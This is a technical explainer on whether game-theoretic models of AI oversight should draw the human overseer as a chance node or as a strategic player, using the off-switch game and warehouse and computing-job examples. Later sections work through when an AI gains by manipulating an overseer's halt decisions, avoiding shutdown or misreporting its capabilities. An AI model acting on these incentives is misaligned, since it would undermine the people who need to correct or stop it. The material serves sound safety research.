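# Modelling the human overseer of an AI as a chance node or as a strategic decision-maker

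## What does it mean to draw a human overseer as a chance node or as a decision node?

Human oversight of an AI system is any arrangement in which a person can inspect, correct or stop what the system does. Researchers who study it mathematically build small models containing the relevant facts, the actions open to the AI, the commands open to the human, and a number for how good each outcome is. They must also assume something about where the human's commands come from. In the field's diagrams, drawing the human as a chance node means treating her as part of the AI's surroundings, like the weather, and writing down the probabilities of what she will do. Drawing her as a decision node means treating her as a player who picks her commands to serve her own goals.

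Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case that fits either drawing. A warehouse operator with no background in robotics supervises a robot arm on wheels, which proposes to pull an item off a top shelf at high speed. The robot's cameras and force sensors can detect that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The operator, down on the floor, cannot. With a sound bracket the grasp is worth 430 to her on average, on a scale where halting the robot is worth 0. With a broken bracket the stack is likely to topple, and the average is −840. Before anyone looks, the chance of a broken bracket is 30%. A pared-down version of Tong's game is enough here: the robot either goes ahead or asks, and if it asks, the operator either waves it through or halts it. (Tong also puts a cost on asking, and has the operator decide whether she is willing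 to step in before she sees the robot's choice.)

In both drawings, an oval marks the state of the bracket, a rectangle marks the robot's choice and a diamond marks the payoff. An arrow runs from the bracket to the robot's choice, because the robot observes the bracket, and another runs from the robot's choice to the operator's command. The bracket, the robot's choice and the command all have arrows into the payoff. The drawings differ only in the shape around the operator's command. If it is an oval, the modeller has to supply a table of probabilities for her commands, for instance one in which she halts nine requests in ten. If it is a rectangle, the modeller instead works out those probabilities by assuming that she chooses her command to maximise the payoff.

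### The diagrams and their mathematics

An influence diagram is an acyclic graph that represents a decision problem using chance, decision and utility nodes. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* takes its definition from Howard and Matheson's work of 1981. An arrow into a decision node shows what the decision-maker knows when she chooses, and an arrow into a chance node shows probabilistic dependence, which need not be causal. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) require arrows into chance nodes to run from cause to effect, which makes the diagram a causal influence diagram. Analysts had mostly used influence diagrams to help someone decide well, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict how a machine learning system will behave after training on some objective.

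With more than one agent, the graph becomes a multi-agent influence diagram. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduced these diagrams as a compact way to write down a game. Each decision node and each utility node belongs to one agent. The node types are as follows.

- A chance node is a variable with conditional probabilities that the modeller supplies: for every combination of values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), a probability for each value it can take. Koller and Milch think of these as moves by nature. Papers on causal diagrams often write "structure node" and make the value a function of the parents and a hidden random term, which comes to the same thing once one averages over that term.
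- A decision node is a variable for which an agent supplies the probabilities, and those can depend only on the node's parents, that is, on what the agent observes.
- A utility node is a number that an agent is trying to make large. An agent with several utility nodes maximises the expected value of their sum.

The mapping from what an agent observes at one decision to the probabilities of its actions is a decision rule. An agent's policy is the set of its decision rules, and a policy profile has one policy for every agent. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, write the probability of a complete outcome under a profile π as

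$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(x,d,u)=\prod_{V\ \text{chance or utility}}\Pr(v\mid pa_V)\;\times\prod_{D\ \text{decision}}\pi_D(d\mid pa_D)$$

where *pa* stands for the values of a node's parents. In words, take every node, look up the probability of its value given its parents, and multiply. Suppose the robot asks when the bracket is broken and otherwise goes ahead, while the operator halts nine requests in ten. The probability that the bracket is broken, the robot asks and she waves it through is 0.3 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.03. Her expected utility is 0.7 × 430 − 0.03 × 840, or about 276. Koller and Milch point out that a decision rule has exactly the same form as the table of a chance node, so fixing a player's rule turns her rectangle into an oval.

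Modelling the operator as a player adds a reason for her rule. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) defines a best response as a policy that gives an agent at least as much expected utility as any alternative, given the others' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every policy is a best response to the rest. Against a robot that asks only about broken brackets, the operator's best response is to halt every request, which raises her expected utility from 276 to 301. If the robot shares her payoff, as it does in Tong's game, it cannot do better than to keep asking only about broken brackets, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

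In a worse equilibrium, the robot always grasps without asking and the operator would approve every request, for an expected utility of 49. Neither can improve the outcome alone, because the robot gains nothing by asking an operator who always approves, and the operator loses nothing by being ready to approve requests that the robot never makes.

### Noise, fixed-rule and strategic overseers

A chance node sometimes represents a human who acts at random, as if tossing a coin. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can disable its own off switch. To treat the human as an ordinary part of the environment, the paper replaces her decision node with a random draw from a fixed distribution, independent of how good the robot's action would be for her. It compares being switched off by such a person to being struck by lightning. A *noise overseer*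 is a human of this kind, whose command depends neither on the AI's conduct nor on what is good for her. In the warehouse, she might halt three requests in ten, regardless of what the shelf looks like or what she cares about.

The definition of a chance node does not require this, since a chance node can have parents and the AI's action can be one of them. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give the example of a future chatbot that is rewarded in training for the time a person spends talking to it. The user can ask it to shut down. The chatbot may be able to steer the conversation so that she does not ask, and it may ignore her if she does, for instance by opening a new chat window. Their model contains a chain of five variables: the chatbot's early conduct, the user's request, the chatbot's decision whether to comply, the actual shutdown, and the user's utility. The request is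 a chance node downstream of the chatbot's early conduct, so the model includes manipulation, because different conduct can lead to a different request. The user is a *fixed-rule overseer*, meaning that the rule leading from what she experiences to what she asks for does not change.

A *strategic overseer* is a decision node, and her rule is a best response to the AI's policy. Suppose the warehouse robot's policy changes so that it asks before every grasp. A request then gives no information about the bracket. Letting the robot proceed has an expected utility of 49 and halting it has 0, so the strategic operator switches from halting the robot at every request to never halting it. The fixed-rule operator still halts it at nine in ten requests, which gives an expected utility of about 5.

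A model can also represent one person with both kinds of node. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI and the human are both players. The AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. If she oversees, a fixed rule in the game's definition uses the situation and the proposed action to determine either a replacement action or a shutdown. She therefore decides strategically whether to step in, but does not choose the correction. Tong, who builds on that game, requires the correction to be the best one given the human's beliefs, though Tong's definition also allows a correction rule from outside the model.

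The choice of node combines two questions that are better kept separate. The first is whether the overseer's command carries information about what she wants. The second is whether her rule for choosing commands changes when the AI's policy changes.

A chance node can convey as much information about the overseer as a decision node can. Tong's robot does not know whether the operator cares more about safety or throughput, and starts by giving each a probability of 50%. A chance node could represent her with a fixed table in which a safety-minded operator halts 90% of requests and a throughput-minded one halts 20%. After one halt, the probability that she is safety-minded would rise, by Bayes' rule, to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. With a noise overseer, whose halts don't depend on her priorities, it would stay at 50%.

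Drawing the overseer as a decision node does not guarantee that her best rule will change with the robot's policy. Koller and Milch say that one decision strategically relies on another when the best rule for the first depends on the rule used for the second. In their example, Alice may poison her neighbour Bob's tree, which blocks her view of the ocean. Bob cannot tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Because the poison affects the tree's survival only through the sickness that Bob sees, his best rule is the same however often Alice poisons the tree. An operator who could inspect the bracket herself would be in Bob's position. She would halt the robot when the bracket was broken, regardless of when the robot tended to ask. Her best rule depends on the robot's policy because she cannot see the bracket.

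| Overseer | Node | Does her command carry information about what she wants? | Does her rule change with the AI's policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Chance | No | No |
| Fixed-rule | Chance | It can, if her wants are among the things her rule depends on | No |
| Strategic | Decision | Usually, unless the same command is best whatever she wants | It can, if the AI's policy affects what her observations mean |

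### Whose model is it?

A human overseer can be represented in the analyst's diagram of the situation, in the AI's training objective, and in the AI's own beliefs, and these representations may differ.

The choice of node is most visibly a design decision in the training objective. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew several proposals for safe AI in a common notation. In reward modelling, where a system learns what to aim for from human feedback, the feedback is a chance variable that depends on the system's past behaviour and the human's unobserved preferences. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where human and AI jointly maximise a reward that only the human knows, the human's actions are decision nodes. Everitt and colleagues note that the two proposals are closely related if the human's actions are treated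 as feedback data. The arrows still differ, because feedback data shapes the reward that the system receives, whereas the cooperative human's actions change the state of the world, and the reward depends directly on her preferences. These differences also matter after training, because a system with frozen parameters keeps acting as if it were optimising its training reward.

A single project can treat the human in more than one way. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which house they have in mind. They define the problem as a two-player game and stress that the human is another agent in it rather than an outside source of feedback. To train the assistant, though, they fixed a model of the human, based partly on recordings of real players, and searched for the assistant's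 best response to it. They then tested the assistant with real people, who were free to adapt.

An AI's objective can also leave out an effect that the analyst's diagram includes. Carey and Everitt examine "indifference" methods, which score an AI as though its early conduct had no effect on whether the human asks for a shutdown. The conduct still has that effect, so the diagram keeps the arrow from conduct to request.

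A player can also have false beliefs about the game, as in an example from Foxabbott and colleagues. A human is testing whether an AI reports its capabilities truthfully. She can see its true capabilities and wants to deploy it only if its report matches them. The AI wrongly believes that she is testing for dangerous capabilities, that she can see only its report, and that she will deploy it if it reports low capabilities. Given those beliefs, a highly capable AI has reason to report low capabilities, but the human sees the mismatch and refuses to deploy it. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of either the true game or the game the AI believes it is playing. Foxabbott and colleagues note in a footnote that one can also read the "true" game as the outside modeller's own beliefs, which seems the safer reading for most oversight models.

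### Why modellers choose a chance node

Carey and Everitt draw the human as a chance node because they are "focusing on the agent's decision problem". They ask what the AI should do about a human who may ask it to stop, which requires a model of her behaviour but not her motives. They also wanted to allow any human policy, while the off-switch game covers only humans who are rational or who err in a particular way, with serious mistakes less likely than minor ones. A chance node can represent someone who is tired, inattentive or wrong about her own interests, whereas a best-responding player can be careless only if the modeller builds the carelessness into her options or her utility.

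Because the human may follow any rule, she may follow a useless one. Carey and Everitt therefore need a separate condition, which they call vigilance. The human is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe and the AI's actual policy, letting it continue would be worse for her in expectation than stopping it. A strategic overseer with the right utility would meet this condition by construction. A human with a fixed rule may be vigilant under one AI policy but not under another, and Carey and Everitt make it part of the AI's task to behave so that she is vigilant.

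Convenience is another reason to draw the human as a chance node. Once the human's rule is fixed, a two-player game becomes a decision problem for one agent, which let Laidlaw and colleagues train their assistant with single-agent methods. Fixing the rule also removes the need to choose between equilibria. The warehouse game has one equilibrium worth 301 and another worth 49, and choosing between them requires a further assumption. Having fewer agents also keeps the diagram simpler. Some versions of reward modelling use earlier AI systems to help produce the feedback, and Everitt, Kumar and colleagues found that drawing those systems as agents complicated the diagram without adding much insight.

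A chance node can still represent a rational human. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) describes how to fill in such a node. The modeller draws the person's decision problem as a separate influence diagram, solves it, and converts her decision nodes into chance nodes that carry the solution. The warehouse operator's table would then read "halt every request", which is the right answer for a robot that asks only about broken brackets. The table would stay the same even if the robot began to ask about everything.

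## If the human's rule stays the same, does the label matter?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *The Off-Switch Game* that a robot has no positive reason to leave its off switch working if the human who might press it is only a chance node. They are right about the human they describe, but she differs from a strategic decision-maker in more than her label, so their remark does not show that the label itself matters.

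### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a human, and the robot moves first. It is considering an action that would be worth $U_a$ to the human and has three options.

- It can act at once, which gives her $U_a$. This covers every way of getting round her, including disabling the switch.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
- It can tell her what it wants to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for $U_a$, or switches it off, for 0.

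The human knows $U_a$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot's goal is to maximise her utility, so the two have the same payoffs. Let $\pi(U_a)$ be the probability that she lets an action worth $U_a$ go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to wait, $\Delta$, as the expected value of waiting minus the better of its two alternatives:

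$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0\}$$

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is better than switching off. If the human decides by tossing a fair coin, she stops half the good actions and half the bad ones, so waiting gives 1 and the robot should act. If she stops only bad actions, waiting gives 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the robot should wait.

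The chance-node human in the remark is like the coin-tosser because her commands do not depend on $U_a$. If she lets the action go ahead with probability $p$ regardless of its value, waiting gives $p\,\mathbb{E}[U_a]$, which cannot exceed the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U_a]$ and 0. Waiting can at most equal that larger value, as it does when she approves everything and both waiting and acting give 2.

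Replacing the player with such a person turns her rectangle in the diagram into an oval and removes the arrow from $U_a$ to her command. Only the missing arrow affects the robot's incentive. If a modeller keeps the arrow and fills the oval with the table "let good actions go ahead, halt bad ones", waiting is worth 6, the same as with a player who chooses that rule. The human in the remark is a noise overseer, whereas a fixed-rule overseer with a good enough rule gives the robot as much reason to wait as a strategic overseer does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the independence assumption in a parenthesis, so their argument is sound, but a hasty reader could think it applies to all chance nodes.

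### How good does her rule have to be?

The main theorem of *The Off-Switch Game* concerns a rational human, who lets an action go ahead exactly when its value is not negative. Then waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching off, whatever it believes about $U_a$, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values. Waiting avoids the losses that acting would risk and she prevents, which come to 4 in the example, and keeps the gains that switching off would lose and she permits, which come to 6. The incentive $\Delta$ is the smaller of the two, or 4 here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to the theorem that free information never has negative value to a decision-maker, since the robot learns from her choice whether $U_a$ is positive.

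A robot that is certain of the value has nothing to learn from her. If it knows that $U_a=u$, the definition of $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta=\begin{cases}-u\,(1-\pi(u)) & \text{if } u\ge 0\\ u\,\pi(u) & \text{if } u<0\end{cases}$$

(The paper prints the two cases the other way round.) Neither expression can be positive. Unless $u=0$, any chance that the human will decide wrongly makes waiting strictly worse than the robot's own best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

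Most overseers fall somewhere between the toddler and the perfect judge. To represent them, the paper introduces a *noisily rational* human, whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise:

$$\pi(U_a;\beta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U_a/\beta}}$$

The parameter β measures how error-prone she is. She becomes rational as β approaches 0, and behaves more and more like the coin-tosser as β grows without limit. With β = 10, she lets 73.1% of the good actions in the example go ahead and 26.9% of the bad ones. Waiting for her then gives 0.6 × 0.731 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.269 × 10, or about 3.31, which is still better than acting.

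| The human's rule | Lets a +10 action go ahead | Lets a −10 action go ahead | Value of waiting | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 1 | Act |
| Noisily rational, β = 30 | 58.3% | 41.7% | 1.83 | Act |
| Noisily rational, β = 10 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 3.31 | Wait |
| Stops only bad actions | 100% | 0% | 6 | Wait |

The robot no longer benefits from deferring to her once β rises above about 24.7, where her chance of a correct decision drops to 60%. A robot that always acts is also right 60% of the time, because the action is good that often. Since either kind of mistake loses 10, the robot should defer to her only if she is right more often than it would be alone.

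For a robot whose belief about $U_a$ follows a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split $\Delta$ into a part that rewards her judgement and a part that penalises her interference. The same split works for any belief if one writes it with a covariance, which measures how closely her approvals track the action's value:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{Cov}\big(\pi(U_a),U_a\big)-\big|\mathbb{E}[U_a]\big|\,\Pr(C)$$

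Here $C$ is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The subtracted term is the value that would be lost through her overruling if it were unrelated to $U_a$. At β = 10 the formula gives 2.22 − 0.91 = 1.31, which is the difference between 3.31 and 2. A noise overseer has a covariance of zero, so only the subtracted term remains. The covariance depends on the human's table of probabilities and the robot's belief, and neither changes when the modeller switches her label between chance node and strategic decision-maker.

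Because the robot's belief also enters the formula, a designer might try to make the robot more willing to wait by making it less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most valuable to its users when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. More uncertainty than that strengthens the incentive to wait but makes the robot less valuable. Too little uncertainty also causes problems. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 of her noisy choices and then decided whether to defer to her. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her utility never deferred, while robots that also tracked the estimate's uncertainty sometimes did.

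### The general result

The result in the worked example holds for every influence diagram in which a human and an AI both have decision nodes. Suppose we fix the human's decision rules and replace each of her decision nodes with a chance node that has the same parents and uses her rule as its table. Every AI policy then has the same expected utility as before, so the AI's best responses are also the same.

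The proof needs only Hammond and colleagues' formula, which gives the probability of a complete outcome as a product with one factor for each node. The factors for the human's decisions come from her decision rules in the original diagram and from chance-node tables in the new one, but the tables contain the same numbers as the rules. Each outcome therefore has the same probability in both diagrams, whatever policy the AI adopts. The AI's expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes, of its utility multiplied by this probability, so it is the same function of the AI's policy in both diagrams, and the same policies maximise it.

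The AI can also learn the same things from a command under either label, because the conditional probabilities come from the same joint distribution. When the noisily rational human with β = 10 approves an action, the probability that it is good rises from 60% to about 80%. When she halts it, the probability falls to about 36%.

Koller and Milch use this conversion to define an optimal decision rule. They turn every decision except the one the rule governs into a chance node, then check whether the rule is optimal in the problem that remains. Anyone who computes a best response in a game already treats the other players this way.

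The proof requires the new chance node to keep all the parents of the old decision node, a condition that the remark in *The Off-Switch Game* drops. It also requires the human's rule to stay fixed while the AI's policy varies. The human's utility node can remain in the diagram, although she no longer maximises it. In the off-switch game, the robot still maximises it for her.

The same method works when the robot is unsure which rule the human follows. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to be the perfect judge or the coin-tosser. Waiting is then worth (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5, the same as with a single table in which she is right 75% of the time. If the robot will deal with her repeatedly, though, the modeller should not average the tables, because her early commands are evidence about her type. Her type then needs its own chance node, with an arrow to each of her commands.

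The result also holds for interactions with many steps. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant share a goal that only the human knows. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that the assistant's best response to a fixed human policy in such a game is the solution to a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a single agent that acts over time without seeing everything that matters. Here the agent is the assistant, and it cannot see the human's goal.

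Such a problem can still be hard after the second player is removed. The Minecraft experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues had more than 10^400 possible goals. A common reinforcement learning algorithm, trained against a fixed model of the human, produced an assistant that built essentially none of the target house. The simulated human needed about 200 building actions with or without it. Laidlaw and colleagues' method learns to predict the human's actions and uses those predictions to plan. Its assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions to 158.

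### An optimum is not always an equilibrium

Relabelling the human as a chance node preserves the AI's side of the problem, but it drops the requirement that, in a Nash equilibrium, her rule be a best response to the AI's policy. A chance node's probability table only has to satisfy the laws of probability.

With β = 10, the robot's best policy is to wait, which gives a payoff of 3.31. If the human is a player who shares the robot's payoff, she can raise this to 6 by halting only bad actions. The two policies are therefore not an equilibrium, even though the robot's policy is optimal against her rule.

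A worse overseer can pass the test. With β = 30, the robot acts without asking, so the human cannot change the result by changing her rule. Her rule and the robot's policy therefore form a Nash equilibrium, like the worse of the two warehouse equilibria, but it is worth only 2. Game theorists exclude such cases with a stricter condition, subgame perfection, which requires best responses even in parts of the game that the players never reach. Hammond and colleagues extend this condition to multi-agent influence diagrams. In this example, the only pair that meets it is a robot that waits and a human who stops only bad actions.

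When the human and the AI share a payoff, a jointly best pair of policies is always a Nash equilibrium, as *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes. If either could do better by changing policy alone, the pair would not be jointly best. The equilibrium worth 2 shows that a Nash equilibrium need not be jointly best. Finding a jointly best pair can also be far harder than finding a best response. There may be several such pairs, because the two parties can often settle on different ways of communicating.

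Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which the human can improve on her fixed rule by communicating better. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and only the human knows which of two shapes she wants. Two blocks are already stacked, and it is her turn. If she wants an L, she can put the next block on top or at the side, but if she wants the other shape, it has to go at the side.

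The usual approach gives the robot a fixed model of a human who chooses as if she were working alone, with a little noise. As the noise shrinks, the modelled human always plays to the side when she wants the other shape, and plays there half the time when she wants an L. Let *b* be the probability that the robot initially gives to the other shape. After seeing a block at the side, it revises this probability to

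$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If *b* is 0.3, the new probability is only 0.46, so the robot still assigns a higher probability to an L and completes one. If she plays on top instead, the robot also completes an L. Whenever *b* is below one third, no move will get her the other shape.

A human who anticipates how the robot will read her moves has reason to change her rule. When she wants an L, she should play on top, which is unambiguous. If she always does this, a block at the side can only mean the other shape, and a robot that expects the new rule will build what she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a class of games called action-separable, this one extra round of replies reaches an equilibrium that is also jointly optimal. The first robot responded sensibly to the rule it assumed. Its reply depends on the human's rule, so relabelling her as a player without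 changing that rule would not have helped.

### Can any rule belong to a player?

Modellers can also go the other way and turn a table of probabilities into a rational player. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object that the original analysis is not fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players and a noisily rational human does not meet that assumption. They keep the human as a player and move her mistakes into her utility function.

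Suppose the human picks the option that is better for her with probability *p* and the worse one otherwise. Because she has only two options, she behaves exactly like a rational player who maximises her utility *u* with probability *p* and −*u* otherwise. A chance move hidden from the robot determines at the start which kind of player she is. Economists call this device a Harsanyi transformation. The robot may then face either kind of human, and the action may be good or bad. The robot has the same payoffs as the rational human and plays a zero-sum game against the "anti-rational" one, who maximises −*u*.

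Averaging over these cases gives the value of waiting:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{wait}]=p_u^{+}\,p_r^{+}\,e_u^{+}+p_u^{-}\,p_{ar}^{-}\,e_u^{-}$$

The symbols $p_u^{+}$ and $p_u^{-}$ are the probabilities that the action is good or bad, and $e_u^{+}$ and $e_u^{-}$ are its average values in those two cases. The human is rational with probability $p_r^{+}$ when the action is good, and anti-rational with probability $p_{ar}^{-}$ when it is bad. The last term of the printed theorem mistakenly uses the probability that she is rational, which would make a perfectly rational human worth 2 in the example instead of 6. The proof has the correct term. The formula covers any belief the robot has, however the human's error rate depends on the action's value. The original analysis of a human who makes mistakes used a normally distributed belief and mainly the logistic rule.

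At β = 10 the formula gives 0.6 × 0.731 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.269 × 10, which is the same 3.31. When *p* is one half, it gives 1. The coin-tosser is now modelled as a rational player who wants the worst for herself half the time, and the robot still has no reason to wait for her. Modelling the human as a decision node does not restore the robot's incentive to leave the off switch alone if her commands carry no information about what is good for her.

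The device is awkward because the robot must keep serving *u* even when the human is maximising −*u*. If −*u* were what she truly wanted, a robot built to serve her ought to help her get it. The model thus gives one person two utility functions, one that she pursues and one that counts as her good, and the modeller alone decides which is which. Benavoli and colleagues call the utility-minimising human counterintuitive and complain that the robot in this version never learns her preferences.

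The human in their own model is more like a real person. She compares two options by their utilities plus random noise, so she errs mainly when the options are close. They reach much the same conclusions as the original paper. If she is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If she makes mistakes, the robot will wait only in some of the cases where it is uncertain about her utility. They add that if communicating with the robot reduces her payoff, a robot certain of her utility will never wait, even if she is rational. A follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), keeps the noise and adds her wish to shut the robot down as a separate variable, which the robot receives along with her preferences.

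The logistic rule can also be read this way. A player who maximises utility plus noise produces exactly the logistic probabilities if the noise on each option follows an extreme value distribution. The human with β = 10 can therefore be described in at least three ways: as a chance node with a logistic table, as a player whose utility sometimes flips sign, or as a player with noisy payoffs. A robot deciding whether to wait for her should use the same 3.31 under each description.

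In a quantal response equilibrium, a generalisation of Nash equilibrium, every player maximises payoff plus noise and correctly anticipates how often the others will choose each action. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2003) proves that a modeller who can choose the noise freely can make this equilibrium match any behaviour in any finite simultaneous-move game, provided every action has some chance of occurring. The result holds even if the noise must average zero and be independent across actions.

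Their construction is easy to adapt to an overseer. Suppose she lets an action worth −10 go ahead 90% of the time, which looks reckless. Add to her payoff for approving it a noise term that is +20 with probability 0.9 and −180 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. She now maximises her utility by approving whenever −10 plus the noise is positive, which still happens 90% of the time.

Calling someone a player therefore places no restriction on a single table of her behaviour. Haile and colleagues conclude that the theory becomes testable only with further assumptions, and recommend limiting how the noise may vary between related games. If the overseer's noise must be the same for good and bad actions, for instance, she cannot approve an action worth +10 less often than one worth −10, so data showing that she did would refute the model. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey agree in *Regular Quantal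 Response Equilibrium* (2005) that testing requires restrictions on the errors, and propose directly modelling how a player's choice probabilities respond to her expected payoffs.

In oversight, calling the human a "player" matters when we ask whether her rule would change if the AI's policy changed. In the basic off-switch game, a player who stops only bad actions has no reason to change her rule when the robot's policy changes, because she can see $U_a$. She may have a reason to change it if the robot knows something she doesn't, as in the warehouse example.

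## Which influence over the human's commands does each model show?

An AI that benefits from continuing to run may try to influence its overseer's commands. A model can predict this only if her commands depend on the AI's behavior. The model must also specify why she responds to that behavior, and assuming that she follows a fixed rule can lead to the opposite prediction about the same AI from assuming that she chooses strategically.

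### Instrumental control incentives

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can raise its own expected utility by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues defined the concept for diagrams with a single decision. They suggest that the common worry about AI systems manipulating their overseers is about an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

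To have an incentive on a variable, the agent must be able to affect it as well as benefit from a change in it. Older definitions required only the benefit. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that under those definitions, a chess program always has an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot bring that about.

Let $D$ be the agent's decision, $X$ the variable and $U$ the agent's utility. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ for the utility if the agent acted as it actually does but $X$ took the value $X_d$. When the agent observes $pa_D$, it has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

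$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid pa_D]\neq \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U\mid pa_D]$$

On the left-hand side, the alternative decision affects the world only through $X$. If that changes the expected utility, the agent's decision affects its utility at least partly through $X$. An AI may change its overseer's mood as a side effect every time it acts, but it has no instrumental control incentive on her mood if its utility does not depend on that mood.

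The diagram alone also shows whether an incentive on $X$ is possible: there must be a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from the agent's decision through $X$ to the agent's utility. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X_d$ always equals $X$. If no path leads from $X$ to the utility, changing $X$ doesn't affect the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal. If there is a path from the decision through $X$ to the utility, some choice of probabilities always creates an incentive, for instance one that makes each variable on the path copy the one before.

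A path therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but not that one exists or how strong it is. For an agent with several decisions, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, applies the test to one decision at a time and treats the others as chance nodes. If there is no path, there is no incentive at that decision, whatever the agent does at the others.

### A persuasive message

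Suppose an AI is working on a long computing job. Every evening its overseer either lets the job run overnight, which is worth 10 to the AI, or halts it, which is worth 0. She lets it run half the time. Before she decides, the AI can send her a cheerful progress report, which reduces its payoff by 1. In the past, such reports have raised the chance of her letting a job run from 50% to 80%.

If the modeller draws her command as a chance node with no arrow from the message, she is a noise overseer. The AI gets 0.5 × 10 = 5 without the message and 5 − 1 = 4 with it, so in this model it sends no message. The diagram alone shows that the AI has no incentive to influence her, because no path leads from the message to her command.

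Adding the arrow and a table with entries of 50% for no message and 80% for a message makes her a fixed-rule overseer. Sending the message now gives the AI 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, compared with 5 for silence, so in this model the AI sends it. If the AI sent the message but the overseer decided as if it had not, the AI would get 5 − 1 = 4 instead of 7. This meets the definition of an instrumental control incentive on her command.

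Carey also gives a test for intent, building on earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. An AI intends to influence a variable if a worse policy would become at least as good as the better one, given the better policy's effect on that variable. Staying silent would be worth 8 if the AI still got the 80% chance, which is more than the 7 from sending the message. By this test, the AI sends the message with the intent to influence her command.

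If the modeller draws the overseer as a decision node, the arrow from the message stays but now shows only that she sees the message before choosing. Her response has to come from her own goals, which the example has not yet specified.

Suppose the job is going well on half of all nights. Letting it run is worth 100 to her if it is going well and nothing if it is not. Halting it frees the computer for other work. She learns the value of that work just before she decides, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If her probability that the job is going well is $p$, letting it run is worth $100p$ to her on average. She therefore lets it run whenever the other work is worth less than $100p$, which happens with probability $p$. Without any message, she lets the job run half the time.

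The 80% figure also makes sense for such a person. Perhaps earlier AI systems rarely sent these messages, and four in five of the messages came from jobs that were going well. She would then have been right to find a message encouraging and to infer almost nothing when none came.

If a new AI sends the message every night, the message is useless as evidence, because it arrives as often on bad nights as on good ones. An overseer who knows this keeps her probability of a good night at 50% and lets the job run half the time, which gives the AI a payoff of 4. If the AI stopped sending the message and she drew no conclusion from the silence, it would get 5, so sending the message leaves the AI worse off.

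The assumption about silence matters. This AI always sends a message, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the overseer should conclude if no message came one evening. If she would take silence as a bad sign and let the job run less than 40% of the time, the AI should keep sending a message even though it does not persuade her. It would still get only 4, less than if messages were impossible.

No other pattern of messages would help this AI on average if she understood the pattern. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the job is going well, averaged over the possible messages, must equal the 50% she started with. Her chance of letting the job run always equals that probability, so it also averages 50%.

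Information can still influence a strategic overseer who has a sharper cut-off. Suppose the other work is always worth 60. Without messages, she halts the job every night because letting it run is worth only 50 to her. If the AI sends its message on every good night and on 60% of bad ones, the probability that the job is going well after a message is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%. Letting it run is then worth 62.5, so she does. Messages arrive on 80% of nights, and the AI gets 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 instead of 0. The messages influence her even though she knows the AI's policy and reasons correctly. However, the AI must stick to that policy, as a trained system with frozen parameters might. If it could choose afresh each night, it would send the message on every bad night too, and she would go back to halting the job.

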